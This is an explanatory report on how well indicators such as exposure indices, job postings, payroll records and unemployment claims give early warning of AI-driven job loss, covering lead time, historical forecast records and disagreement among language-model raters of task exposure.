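# Early-warning indicators for AI-driven job loss and how much lead time they give

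## What counts as an early warning, and how a shock reaches the data

An early-warning indicator of AI-driven job loss is a published measure that changes before the jobs are lost. Candidates include scores of how much of each occupation's work AI could do, AI companies' statistics on how people use their products, surveys of firms, counts of online vacancies, payroll records and unemployment benefit claims. Governments want such measures because help for workers takes time to arrange and the unemployment rate, the figure most people watch, changes only at the end of the process by which a new technology puts people out of work.

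Displacement here means losing work because a machine now does it. It can happen when an employer lays off people whose tasks AI has taken over, or keeps everyone but stops hiring. Either becomes a policy problem once it affects enough people, and its speed matters as much as its size. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), argues that a transformation over three years is a different policy problem from one over twenty, because a fast one could displace many workers at once.

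A general hiring slump, which can follow a rise in interest rates, hurts many of the same people as AI-driven job loss and can look much like it in the data. The two call for different remedies, so a good indicator has to distinguish them. A warning is a false alarm if no harm follows it.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most research on AI and employment treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, only some of which AI can do. For the United States, the task lists come from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a free database that the Department of Labor sponsors. Version 25.1, from 2020, has task statements for 923 of its 1,016 occupations. People who do the job and experts on it rate how important, relevant and frequent each task is.

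A hypothetical bookkeeper at a small accounting practice spends 40% of her week entering transactions, 25% matching them against bank statements, 20% chasing late payers and 15% explaining accounts to clients. If software can do the first two tasks, 65% of her hours are exposed to AI. Bookkeepers would therefore rank high on an exposure index, which scores each occupation by how much of its work AI could do or speed up. But the practice wouldn't necessarily need 65% fewer bookkeepers. The owner may never buy the software, may have her spend the freed hours on late payers, or may take on more clients.

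The task lists also go out of date. The notes to O*NET 31.0 list 208 updated occupations, 49 of which gained newly emerging tasks. At that pace, covering all of the roughly one thousand occupations would take about five such updates, while AI models change a good deal within a year.

### The chain from capability to unemployment

AI would reach the bookkeeper in steps. A model becomes able to do one of her tasks, and people start using it. Managers notice and revise their plans, perhaps by dropping next year's junior post from the budget. Vacancies fall, and then hiring does. Employment falls as staff retire or move on and nobody replaces them. Finally, the people who would have held those jobs, and any workers employers lay off, start to appear in unemployment insurance claims and the jobless rate.

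| Link in the chain | Indicator that records it | What can stop the shock there |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do a task | Exposure indices | Cost, law or habit keeps people from using it |
| People use AI for the task | AI companies' usage logs | Workers produce more in the same hours |
| Firms change their plans | Surveys of firms | Managers change their minds, or credited AI with a decision they made for other reasons |
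| Vacancies fall | Online job postings | Firms hire as many people through other channels |
| Hiring falls | Payroll records, especially for workers aged 22 to 25 | Fewer people quit, so headcount holds |
| Employment falls | Payroll records and official jobs figures | Workers find jobs in other occupations |
| Claims and the jobless rate rise | Insurance claims and household surveys | Nothing: the harm has arrived |

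Indicators near the top of the table give plenty of notice, but the job losses they point to may never happen. The European Training Foundation (2026), an EU agency, warns that theoretical measures of exposure often overestimate displacement because they focus on technical feasibility. High exposure does not always lead to high use. Brookings, the Washington think tank, points out in a review of the evidence that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on actual use. Use can also spread without job losses. SIEPR cites a study of firms that bought AI services for their staff, in which employment grew by 10% over the two years after adoption.

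Uncertainty builds up quickly along the chain. If each step had a 70% chance of leading to the next, a signal at the first link would lead to higher unemployment about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). A fall in vacancies would lead to higher unemployment 34% of the time, and a fall in hiring 49% of the time. The 70% is made up, and real steps are neither equally likely nor independent, but a high exposure score is a weak warning for roughly this reason.

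Indicators near the bottom of the table have the opposite problem. In June 2026 California launched a dashboard that uses unemployment insurance claims to track AI-related job loss. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, describe it as a joint project with the state's Employment Development Department. The trade press called it an early-warning system, the first in the country according to Stephens (2026), in *California launches early-warning system to track AI-driven layoffs*. But people file claims after they lose their jobs, so the tracker comes too late for the first people affected. It could still give notice of wider losses if they began in a few occupations and then spread.

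A shock can also skip the last links, or reach them without showing up in layoff data. If a share *s* of workers leave or lose their jobs each month, and a share *f* of the unemployed find one, the jobless rate settles at *s*/(*s* + *f*), ignoring people who enter or leave the workforce. With *s* at 1% and *f* at 25%, the rate is 3.8%. If *f* drops to 20% because firms hire less, the rate rises to 4.8% with no extra layoffs.

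Recent American data look more like a slowdown in job finding than a wave of dismissals. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) of the Richmond Fed, in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, attribute almost all of the recent rise in unemployment to a fall in the rate at which people leave unemployment. Kaymak (2026) of the Cleveland Fed, in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that workers in AI-exposed occupations are not losing or leaving their jobs any faster, but are taking longer to find new ones.

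Young people who can't find a first job may never show up in the unemployment figures. The Dallas Fed attributes the lower employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations mainly to fewer of them moving straight from outside the workforce into a job. A graduate who never gets a first job has not been laid off and usually can't claim unemployment insurance, and one who stops looking is not counted in the official unemployment rate. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, by UCLA economists Fairlie and Wu (2026), counts graduates who say they want a job alongside the officially unemployed, which raises the group's unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points. An official who watched only insurance claims and the unemployment rate could therefore miss a good part of the harm.

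### Lead time

Suppose vacancies for bookkeepers turn down twelve months before unemployment among bookkeepers rises. A government doesn't get twelve months' notice, because three things eat into the gap:

- Time to detect. Monthly counts bounce around, and several months may have to pass before anyone can tell a real fall from chance.
- Time to publish, or publication delay: the time between an event and the release of the data that record it.
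- Time to act. Legislatures have to pass laws, and agencies have to find money and staff.

Lead time is the time between the day a warning is public and credible and the day the harm arrives. It is given by *L* = *G* − *D* − *P*, where *G* is the gap between the indicator's move and the harm, *D* is the time to detect the move, and *P* is the publication delay. The warning is fully useful only if *L* is longer than the time needed to act. With a gap of twelve months, five months to detect and two to publish, the lead time is five months, so a retraining scheme that takes nine months to set up would open four months after the harm arrives.

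The word "credible" matters in that definition because first figures get revised. On December 4, 2026, the Labor Department reported a loss of 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. The same report cut 78,000 jobs from the earlier figures for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The first figures for those two months had overstated job growth by nearly as much as economists expected for all of November.

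Detection can take much longer than five months when the affected group is small or the cause is in doubt. The best-known attempt to find the first workers affected is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which looked for early signs of wider effects in monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. SIEPR notes that, after allowing for other possible causes, the decline among entry-level workers was not notable until 2024. The Stanford team first documented it in August 2025. A year later, they still called their results descriptive and said that the data alone could not establish how much of the change AI had caused. Economists still disagree about whether to believe the warning.

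### Separating displacement from a slump

Slower hiring in AI-exposed occupations doesn't by itself point to AI. In the companion piece *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) calculate that less-exposed workers account for roughly half of the fall in job-finding since mid-2023. They conclude that AI exposure is an important but not dominant factor.

The usual tool for separating the two causes is difference-in-differences, which measures how the gap between two groups changed after an event, here usually the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For example, suppose an employment index is set to 100 in that month for both young bookkeepers, whose work is exposed to AI, and young electricians, whose work mostly isn't. If two years later the bookkeepers are at 90 and the electricians at 105, the electricians' 5-point gain is taken as the economy's effect on young workers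 in general. The bookkeepers lost 10 points, so the estimated effect of AI is a loss of 15 points.

That estimate holds only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. In November 2021 the bookkeepers were at 104 and the electricians at 96, so the bookkeepers lost 8 points relative to the electricians in the year before ChatGPT. Two more years of the same drift would produce a relative loss of 16 points, slightly more than the 15 attributed to AI. A divergence that began before the event is called a pre-trend, and it weakens the case that the event caused what came after.

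This objection is serious in the debate over AI and jobs. A study by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, which Brookings reviews, found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. That timing better fits the rise in interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began in March of that year. A decline that began before ChatGPT doesn't settle the matter, since it may be a correction of some earlier distortion. The Stanford team argues that by November 2022 exposed young workers had only returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers, and that the later decline took them below it.

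Even if two groups followed parallel trends before the event, a gap that opens afterward may have another cause. Brookings lists other ways in which exposed occupations differ from the rest, including how much firms over-hired during the pandemic, how easily people can work from home, and how much employers rely on immigrants. Any of these could have pushed the two groups apart after 2022. The choice of comparison group therefore matters, and Fairlie and Wu used two, older college graduates and young people without a degree. They also chose not to set a single starting date for AI's effects, because firms adopted the technology gradually.

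### The position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, US data show no economy-wide displacement. Unemployment was 4% in November (CBS News, *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Federal Reserve Board staff judge the labour-market effects so far "small and somewhat mixed", with most of the transition probably still to come (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). Findings on young workers conflict. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimate that highly exposed occupations employ about 19% fewer 22- to 25-year-olds than they would if young people's jobs there had grown at the same rate as in less-exposed occupations, though the gap shrinks when they account for education (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, 2026). Fairlie and Wu, using household survey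 data for summer 2026, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to either of two comparison groups. Economists also disagree on whether unemployment has risen faster in exposed occupations. Kaymak finds that it has, while SIEPR reports a rise since 2022 of 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 for the least exposed. Exposure indices rank occupations differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

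## Which indicators gave warning of earlier shocks

Economists can't yet tell whether the recent figures on young workers are an early warning or a false alarm, but they can check how earlier warnings turned out. Three kinds of indicator have a long enough record to check: official forecasts of how fast each occupation will grow, scores of how vulnerable each occupation is to a new technology, and the business-cycle measures that central banks use to anticipate unemployment. An indicator is a more credible guide to AI if it identified the right occupations before the jobs were lost.

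### Official forecasts

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has forecast the growth of occupations for about 80 years. It writes its Occupational Outlook series for students, job-seekers and careers advisers, and for much of that time it gave few numbers. In 1963 it expected supersonic airliners to hold down airline employment, and in 1974 it expected large shopping centres to reduce the number of truck deliveries.

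Maxim Massenkoff, an economist who also co-writes reports on AI use for Anthropic, used a language model to turn old Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) forecasts into numbers and compared them with what happened in a 2025 working paper, *How predictable is job destruction?* According to *Predicting Job Loss?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, occupations that the BLS expected to grow strongly did grow significantly more than those it expected to stagnate or shrink. But the forecasts were not much better than assuming that each occupation would keep growing at the previous decade's rate. Massenkoff infers that jobs generally disappear over decades rather than years.

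The Indicator from Planet Money's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), a radio episode with Massenkoff among its guests, reported that BLS forecasts got the direction of change right roughly 70% of the time. Over two decades, the third of occupations with the best forecasts grew by 57% and the third with the worst by 12%. The forecasts are good enough for a teenager choosing a career but less useful to a government, because even the occupations with the worst prospects grew on average. Extending a trend cannot foresee a break in it, such as rapid displacement of workers by AI would be, and forecasts that do only slightly better than trend extension give little reason to expect warning of one.

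In its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, which covers the forecasts for 2014 to 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports that it got the direction of employment change right 86% of the time. Direction is an easy test because most occupations grow in most decades. Of the 22 major occupational groups, 18 grew, so predicting growth for all of them would have been right 82% of the time. The BLS projected that two groups would shrink, and four did. It also compared its forecasts with a naive model in which every occupation keeps its share of total employment. That model is easier to beat than Massenkoff's because it ignores trends. The BLS's total error was 17% smaller than the naive model's for the major groups and 7% smaller for detailed occupations.

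For early warning, forecast errors on the steepest declines matter most. A Bureau of Labor Statistics article on automation compared official forecasts with outcomes for 27 occupations that well-known writings had cited as examples of jobs at risk. Five of the occupations lost more than a fifth of their jobs between 2008 and 2018.

| Occupation | Actual change, 1999–2009 | BLS forecast, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
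|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Surgeons (except ophthalmologists) | −8.0% | +17.0% | −30.0% |
| Journalists | −19.6% | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Ticket agents | −35.9% | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| All 27 occupations | +8.5% | +7.8% | +7.5% |

In all five cases, the previous decade's rate was closer to the outcome than the forecast was. The comparison is rough because the figures for 1999–2009 leave out the self-employed, and choosing the worst forecasts after the fact makes the past trend look like a better predictor than it is. The trend was a worse guide than the forecast for interpreters and translators, whose number nearly tripled between 1999 and 2009 and then grew by 49%, against a forecast of 22%. Still, in all five cases the BLS expected a steep decline to level off or reverse, and it continued. Automation was not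 clearly the cause of these declines. BLS researchers attribute most of the fall in telemarketing to do-not-call registries and caller ID, and most of the further decline they expect among programmers to offshoring.

The forecasts also don't show when employment will change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August 2026, projects that total employment will grow by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035. It gives no figures for the years in between, so an occupation that shrinks a little every year would look the same as one that loses as many jobs all at once in 2028.

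If occupations usually shrink slowly, many of the people in them can move in time. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) used records on the entire Swedish population to measure what workers lost when their occupations shrank. They compared the 1986 and 2018 editions of the American Occupational Outlook Handbook to find occupations that had shrunk by at least a quarter, then followed Swedes who had worked in those occupations in 1985 and similar Swedes who had not. The BLS's forecasts for the United States correlated strongly with later changes in the same occupations in Sweden, which is some evidence in favour of the forecasts.

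Over the 28 years to 2013, workers who started in a declining occupation lost about 5% of their cumulative earnings and 2% of their cumulative employment. Compared with people in similar occupations and industries, they lost about 2% and 1%. The worst-paid third of each occupation lost 8–11% of earnings. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost employment. A 2% loss over 28 years is less than seven months of work, including about two months of unemployment, so even a severe occupational decline would barely show in the jobless rate.

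Sweden has strong unions and spends heavily on retraining, but Edin and his co-authors found similarly modest losses in the United States, with noisier estimates. Speed may matter more than the country, because these occupations declined slowly, over about thirty years. The Swedish losses were worse during the recessions of the early 1990s and 2008, when workers had fewer other jobs to move to.

### Vulnerability scores

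In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder tried to work out which American jobs employers could move abroad now that broadband was cheap. He asked whether the work had to happen in a particular place, and whether its quality would suffer if people did it remotely. By this test, data-entry clerks, programmers and call-centre workers were at risk, but janitors were not. Blinder scored occupations from 0 to 100 and estimated that between 22% and 29% of US jobs were at high risk of moving abroad.

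Ozimek's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019) compared the offshorability scores with a decade of job growth in 414 occupations, using the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and found no relationship. Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes a news report that, of the 26 occupations Blinder rated highly offshorable, 15 had added jobs and 11 had cut them, for a total loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years.

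Blinder was right about which work people could do remotely. The share of people working from home rose most in the occupations he had scored highest. But he was wrong about how firms would use the technology. They let Americans work from home rather than hiring abroad. Ozimek wrote his report for Upwork, an online marketplace for remote freelancers that had an interest in this conclusion, but his figures on job growth come from the government.

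The lack of a correlation doesn't mean that offshoring did no harm. Programmers and call-centre workers both ranked high on Blinder's list. The BLS article reports that the number of programmers fell by 41% between 2008 and 2018, with offshoring an important factor, while customer service representatives increased by 32% despite a marked rise in offshoring. Someone reading the list in 2007 could not have told which occupation would shrink. Offshorable occupations might also have grown faster than the rest if none of the work had gone abroad, and Ozimek's comparison can't rule that out.

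The most famous vulnerability score comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who concluded in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation in the next decade or two. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, a working paper from the Melbourne Institute, set out how they reached the number:

1. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning experts labelled 70 occupations as either fully automatable or not. They judged 37 of them automatable.
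2. Frey and Osborne chose nine job characteristics from the O*NET database, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. These stood for three things that machines did badly: handling awkward objects, creative work and dealing with people.
3. They fitted a statistical model relating the 70 labels to the nine characteristics, and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation.
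4. They classed every occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more as high risk and counted everyone in it. Those occupations held 47% of US jobs in 2010.

The predictions therefore depend on the 70 labels, and Coelli and Borland found some of them hard to defend. The experts labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff and designing accounting systems. They were also told to assume that any data a machine needed would be available. Gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs, so the assumption removed some of the work that is hardest to automate. Coelli and Borland's 2019 argument that interpreting information was beyond AI now looks weaker, because Anthropic counts financial analysts among the occupations most exposed to it.

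Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's scores on US employment between 2013 and 2018. Because the scores estimated what machines could do, not what employers would choose to do, they tested whether occupations with higher scores had done worse than others, rather than whether 47% of jobs were disappearing. The scores added nothing to an older classification, which sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual or cognitive. Five years is a short time to test a prediction that runs to about 2033, so the result doesn't refute Frey and Osborne. But a government that used the scores as a guide in 2013 would have gained nothing from them in the first five years that the older classification didn't already offer.

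Economists developed the older classification after computers had already changed office work, an advantage no early-warning indicator has. According to the BLS article, in the late 1980s they thought computers mainly reduced demand for less skilled workers. They turned to routine, middle-skilled jobs only after wage gaps at the bottom had stopped widening in the late 1990s.

In the same article, employment in 27 at-risk occupations grew by 7.5% over a longer period, from 2008 to 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6% for all jobs. Ten of these occupations, including fast-food workers and truck drivers, had seen little effect from earlier computing, so robots and AI were the main threat to them. Employment in those ten grew by 13.9%. It grew by 2.7% in the other 17, which earlier software and the internet had already reached, and eleven of them shrank. In 2012 a San Francisco start-up demonstrated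 a machine that reportedly made 350 hamburgers an hour, and some writers expected such machines to cut fast-food employment by a quarter or more by about 2030. Fast-food employment rose by almost 30% between 2008 and 2018.

Two of the article's reasons for the misses, that demand can grow and that firms can give people new tasks, also apply to the bookkeeper. A third is that one job title can cover many different jobs. Rapid decline is also rare. Losing 47% of jobs in 20 years means losing more than a quarter each decade, and only 15% of occupations, with 9% of jobs, shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018. A score that puts nearly half of all jobs in that category will produce mostly false alarms unless the new technology affects jobs very differently from earlier ones. The BLS figures stop in 2019, before generative AI, so they can't show whether its effect is different.

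Nearly all of these checks count people who have jobs. Such totals can hide job loss, since an occupation can grow while its less productive workers lose their jobs. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, point out that studies of automation risk did not directly examine unemployment, mainly because there were no data by occupation, place and month. They assembled such data from state unemployment insurance offices for 2010 to 2020.

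### Robots and the China trade shock

The effects of a shock can be hard to establish even in hindsight. Anthropic notes in its paper on AI and the labour market that studies of industrial robots reach opposing conclusions and that economists still debate how many jobs the China shock destroyed. The China shock was the surge of Chinese imports into the United States that began in the 1990s and sped up after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

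Factory closures were visible at the time, but economists took years to attribute them to a common cause and measure the effect. *The China Syndrome*, by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, did the most to establish the link and gave the best-known estimate of what trade had done to manufacturing towns. It appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2013, twelve years after China joined the World Trade Organization. Blinder's 2007 warning was mainly about service jobs.

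The dispute over the size of the loss comes from the method. Economists rarely have a second country to compare with, so they compare places within one. A common measure of a place's exposure to the shock is

*E*ᵢ = Σₖ *s*ᵢₖ × *g*ₖ

where *s*ᵢₖ is the share of place *i*'s workers who are in industry *k*, and *g*ₖ is the national growth in imports per worker in that industry. A town with half its workers in furniture gets a high score if furniture imports surge. For robots, *g*ₖ is the growth in robots per worker. Researchers then ask whether the places with high scores lost more jobs.

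Suppose that employment falls by 6% in a furniture town and rises by 2% in a town of the same size with no furniture factories, and that both would have grown at the same rate without the imports. The gap is 8 points. To turn it into a national loss, somebody has to decide what the second town would have done on its own:

- If it would have grown by 2% anyway, imports cost the furniture town 8% of its jobs and the second town nothing. The two together lost 4%.
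- If it would have stood still, and grew only because people and firms moved in from the furniture town, the two together lost 2%.
- If it would have grown by 4%, and lost orders because the furniture workers had less to spend, the two together lost 6%.

The data fit a national loss of 2%, 4% or 6%, and comparing the two towns cannot show which is correct. Economists who agree on the gap between the towns can therefore disagree by a factor of three on the national total.

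The measured effect of robots on employment also depends on what researchers compare. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States and found that robots reduced employment and wages. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across countries and found no significant fall in total employment. Comparisons of firms can even show a positive effect. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which firms that adopt robots become more productive and expand their workforce, possibly at the expense of competitors or of their own production workers. When a firm takes customers from a rival, it adds jobs while the rival cuts them, and a study of adopting firms counts only the new jobs. The same caution applies to the finding, cited by SIEPR, that employment grew at firms that bought AI services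 for their staff.

### Business-cycle indicators

Recessions recur, so the indicators that central banks use to anticipate them have been tested several times. In *How Useful are ‘Leading’ Labour Market Indicators at Forecasting the Unemployment Rate?*, written for the Reserve Bank of Australia, Tan (2025) first measured how closely quarterly changes in each indicator tracked percentage changes in the unemployment rate, both in the same quarter and a quarter later. She then tested whether the indicators improved forecasts.

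Tan fitted a model to the data available up to a given quarter, predicted unemployment up to two years ahead, then added a quarter of data and repeated the process, covering 1989 to 2019. She compared the errors with those of two simple benchmarks, one that assumes unemployment will not change and one that predicts its next change from its last. The combined index is a simple average of standardised changes in vacancies, job advertisements and consumers' expectations.

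| Indicator | Data from | Correlation with unemployment, same quarter | Correlation with unemployment one quarter later | Result against the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements (ANZ–Indeed) | 1980 | −0.69 | −0.57 | Better for three quarters |
| Official count of vacancies | 1980 | −0.47 | −0.40 | Better, but less accurate than advertisements |
| New online advertisements | 2006 | −0.64 | −0.53 | History too short for a reliable test |
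| Consumers' unemployment expectations | 1980 | 0.18 | 0.30 | No better |
| Hiring intentions, business survey | 1989 | −0.14 | −0.50 | No better |
| Hiring intentions, the bank's talks with firms | 2003 | −0.34 | −0.60 | No better |
| Combined index | 1980 | −0.59 | −0.56 | Better for six quarters |

A negative correlation means that unemployment tends to rise when the indicator falls. At −0.57, changes in job advertisements account for about a third of the variation in the next quarter's change in unemployment (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Advertisements track unemployment more closely in the same quarter than a quarter ahead, so they partly reflect a downturn already under way. The three-quarter advantage over the benchmarks gives only modest notice, and little of it remains after a month or two for publication and a few more months to confirm the signal.

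Hiring intentions have some of the strongest correlations with unemployment a quarter later and much weaker ones in the same quarter, as a good leading indicator should. Yet forecasts that used them were no better than the benchmarks. Tan suggests that this is partly because the surveys mostly cover private industry and leave out health care, education and public administration. The bank's talks with firms also go back only to 2003, so they cover few downturns. Her result is a reason for caution about surveys that ask firms whether they plan to hire fewer people because of AI.

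The test is limited because Australia had only one recession between 1989 and 2019, in the early 1990s, and a milder slowdown after 2008. The statistics bureau also suspended its vacancy survey from May 2008 to November 2009, so Tan had to use estimates for much of that slowdown.

An indicator can also become unreliable because employers change their behavior. For decades American forecasters followed the Help-Wanted Index, the Conference Board's measure of the volume of job advertisements in major newspapers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job openings and the Help-Wanted Index* (2004) compared it with the job openings rate from the agency's survey of employers. Between December 2000 and November 2001 the index fell by 42% and the openings rate by 30%.

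Part of the gap may come from employers moving their advertisements from newspapers to websites, which would have lowered the index without any loss of jobs. If that explained the whole gap, the share of openings advertised in newspapers would have fallen by about 17% in eleven months (1 − 0.58/0.70). Differences in scope and definition may also explain some of it, and the employer survey was new and had larger errors in its first year. Nobody could have separated these causes at the time, and a forecaster who watched only the newspapers would have overstated the slump. Online postings have since replaced newspapers as the standard source, and another change in how firms recruit could distort them in the same way.

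### Which records carry over to AI

Business-cycle indicators have a track record only for recessions. They measure demand for labour across a whole economy, and past technology shocks to single occupations were too small and slow to move them. The United States lost about 176,000 programming jobs between 2008 and 2018, or roughly 1,500 a month in an economy of more than 150 million jobs. A general fall in job advertisements can signal that unemployment may rise within a few quarters, but it can't show whether AI or interest rates caused the fall.

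Of these indicators, only the official forecasts have a long record on occupational decline, whatever its cause, and that record covers slow decline. They rank occupations reasonably well, but little better than the last decade's trend does, and they badly underestimated several of the steepest falls. Blinder's scores failed to predict job loss, and Frey and Osborne's added no predictive power in their first five years. The routine-work classification did better, but economists devised it late. AI companies' usage logs can't be tested against an earlier shock.

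Much current research looks for falls in vacancies or hiring among the occupations with the highest exposure scores. But the record of job advertisements as a warning indicator comes from forecasting national unemployment, which is not evidence that they can identify the occupations a new technology will shrink.

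## Task-exposure indices

Researchers usually start with an exposure index to identify occupations that AI might shrink. The newer indices, unlike Frey and Osborne's scores, rate each of an occupation's tasks separately and then combine the ratings, so a reader can see which tasks produced a high score.

### From tasks to a score

Most recent indices follow a scale that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, published in 2023 in *GPTs are GPTs*. For each task they asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would let a worker finish in half the time or less with no loss of quality. Building such an index takes four steps:

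1. Researchers list each occupation's tasks, normally from O*NET. Version 30.2 holds 18,796 pairs of occupation and task.
2. Raters, who may be people or language models, give a task 1 if a language model alone could halve the time, 0.5 if it could do so only with added software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise.
3. Researchers give each task a weight, ideally its share of working time.
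4. They multiply each rating by its weight and add up the results.

An occupation's score is Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ is the rating of task *i*, *w*ᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

A hypothetical hospital clerk spends 50% of her time drafting letters, 30% updating patient records and 20% handing out paper files. A chatbot can halve the time she spends on letters, so that task scores 1. Updating records scores 0.5 because the AI would need software connecting it to the hospital's database. Handing out files scores 0. Her overall score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65.

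A rating of 1 means only that AI would at least halve the time a task takes, so the 65% isn't the share of her job that AI could do. She would save at least 25% of her week on letters now and another 15% on records once the hospital had the software, or at least 40% in total.

The score also depends on how tasks are weighted. If all three tasks counted equally, the clerk would score 0.5. Eloundou and colleagues weighted tasks by whether O*NET classes them as core or supplemental. Anthropic's economists ask Claude how long each task takes. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) derives time shares from how often workers told O*NET they do each task.

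Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 rate work activities, and the two agreed on 66% of the activities compared. Most researchers have since used only language models to estimate what AI can do, because a model can rate all of O*NET cheaply.

### Disagreement between raters

Indices built by different methods agree only weakly. Frank and colleagues compared scores from a decade of studies and found that, on average, one score explained 11% of the variation in another. Some pairs ranked occupations in opposite orders. The scores differ partly because the studies covered different technologies, from industrial robots to language models.

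Raters also disagree when they use the same scale on the same tasks. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the Eloundou instructions to three leading models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Pairs of models agreed on 57% to 73% of task labels, and the average score ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model, according to a summary in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026). Accountants rank as highly exposed in Claude 4.5's ratings but much lower in Gemini 2.5's, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work.

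In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in Britain. They had nine models from three companies rate 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of occupations, then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each activity was to their job. Their threshold was a 25% saving of time, lower than Eloundou's.

The nine models produced similar rankings but very different scores. The rank correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1% with one model and 38% with another.

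Henseke and colleagues also measured which changes disturb the ranking most, using a reliability score on which 1 means that two ratings order the tasks identically:

| What changes between two ratings | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing but chance (same model, same instructions) | 0.96 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.89 for GPT-4o |
| Wording of the instructions | 0.85 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.84 |
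| Company that makes the model | 0.76 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.75 |

Running the same model twice therefore makes its scores look more reliable than they are. Averaging all nine models raises reliability from 0.75 to 0.96, but it can't remove an error that all the models share. The models were trained on much of the same text, which probably includes a lot of writing about which jobs AI threatens.

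Raters don't always disagree this much. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* builds an index of tasks that AI could learn through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Its three raters, all recent models, produced occupation scores that correlate at about 0.97. The instructions' check for physical work, on which the raters agreed for about 95% of tasks, may have helped. But close agreement shows only that the models interpreted the question in the same way.

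### Design choices

Mouchel and colleagues tested the value of 0.5 that Eloundou's scale gives to tasks that need added software. Data cannot determine this value, because it is a judgment about how much to count software that may be built later. The researchers recalculated the number of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5, first from Eloundou's 2023 ratings and then from new ratings by seven freely available models.

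| Value given to tasks that need added software or images | Eloundou's ratings (millions of workers) | New ratings (millions) | New ratings, adjusted to fit use of Claude (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 (the usual choice) | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With Eloundou's ratings, the count of exposed workers rises thirteenfold from the top of the table to the bottom, although nothing about AI or the workers has changed. The hospital clerk's score shows why. It is 0.65 if software-dependent tasks get their usual weight, 0.80 if they count in full, and exactly 0.50 if they are left out, which drops her from the list of people above 0.5. Many real occupations score close to 0.5 for the same reason.

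The background material that raters receive matters nearly as much. Mouchel and colleagues gave their models recent news and research about AI, descriptions of working conditions, and an instruction to break each task into parts and judge it by the part that takes longest. This cut the number of workers with an exposure score above 0.5 from 69 million to 39 million, before any adjustment to fit use of Claude.

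The adjusted new exposure ratings rank occupations in much the same order as Eloundou's (a correlation of 0.91), but some occupations' scores changed a lot. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The share of workers in occupations rated above 0.5 fell from 4.7% to 0.5% in the lowest-paid fifth and rose from 34% to 38% in the best-paid fifth. A retraining scheme that set its eligibility cutoff at 0.5 would therefore help different people depending on which ratings it used.

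### What a change of rater does to conclusions

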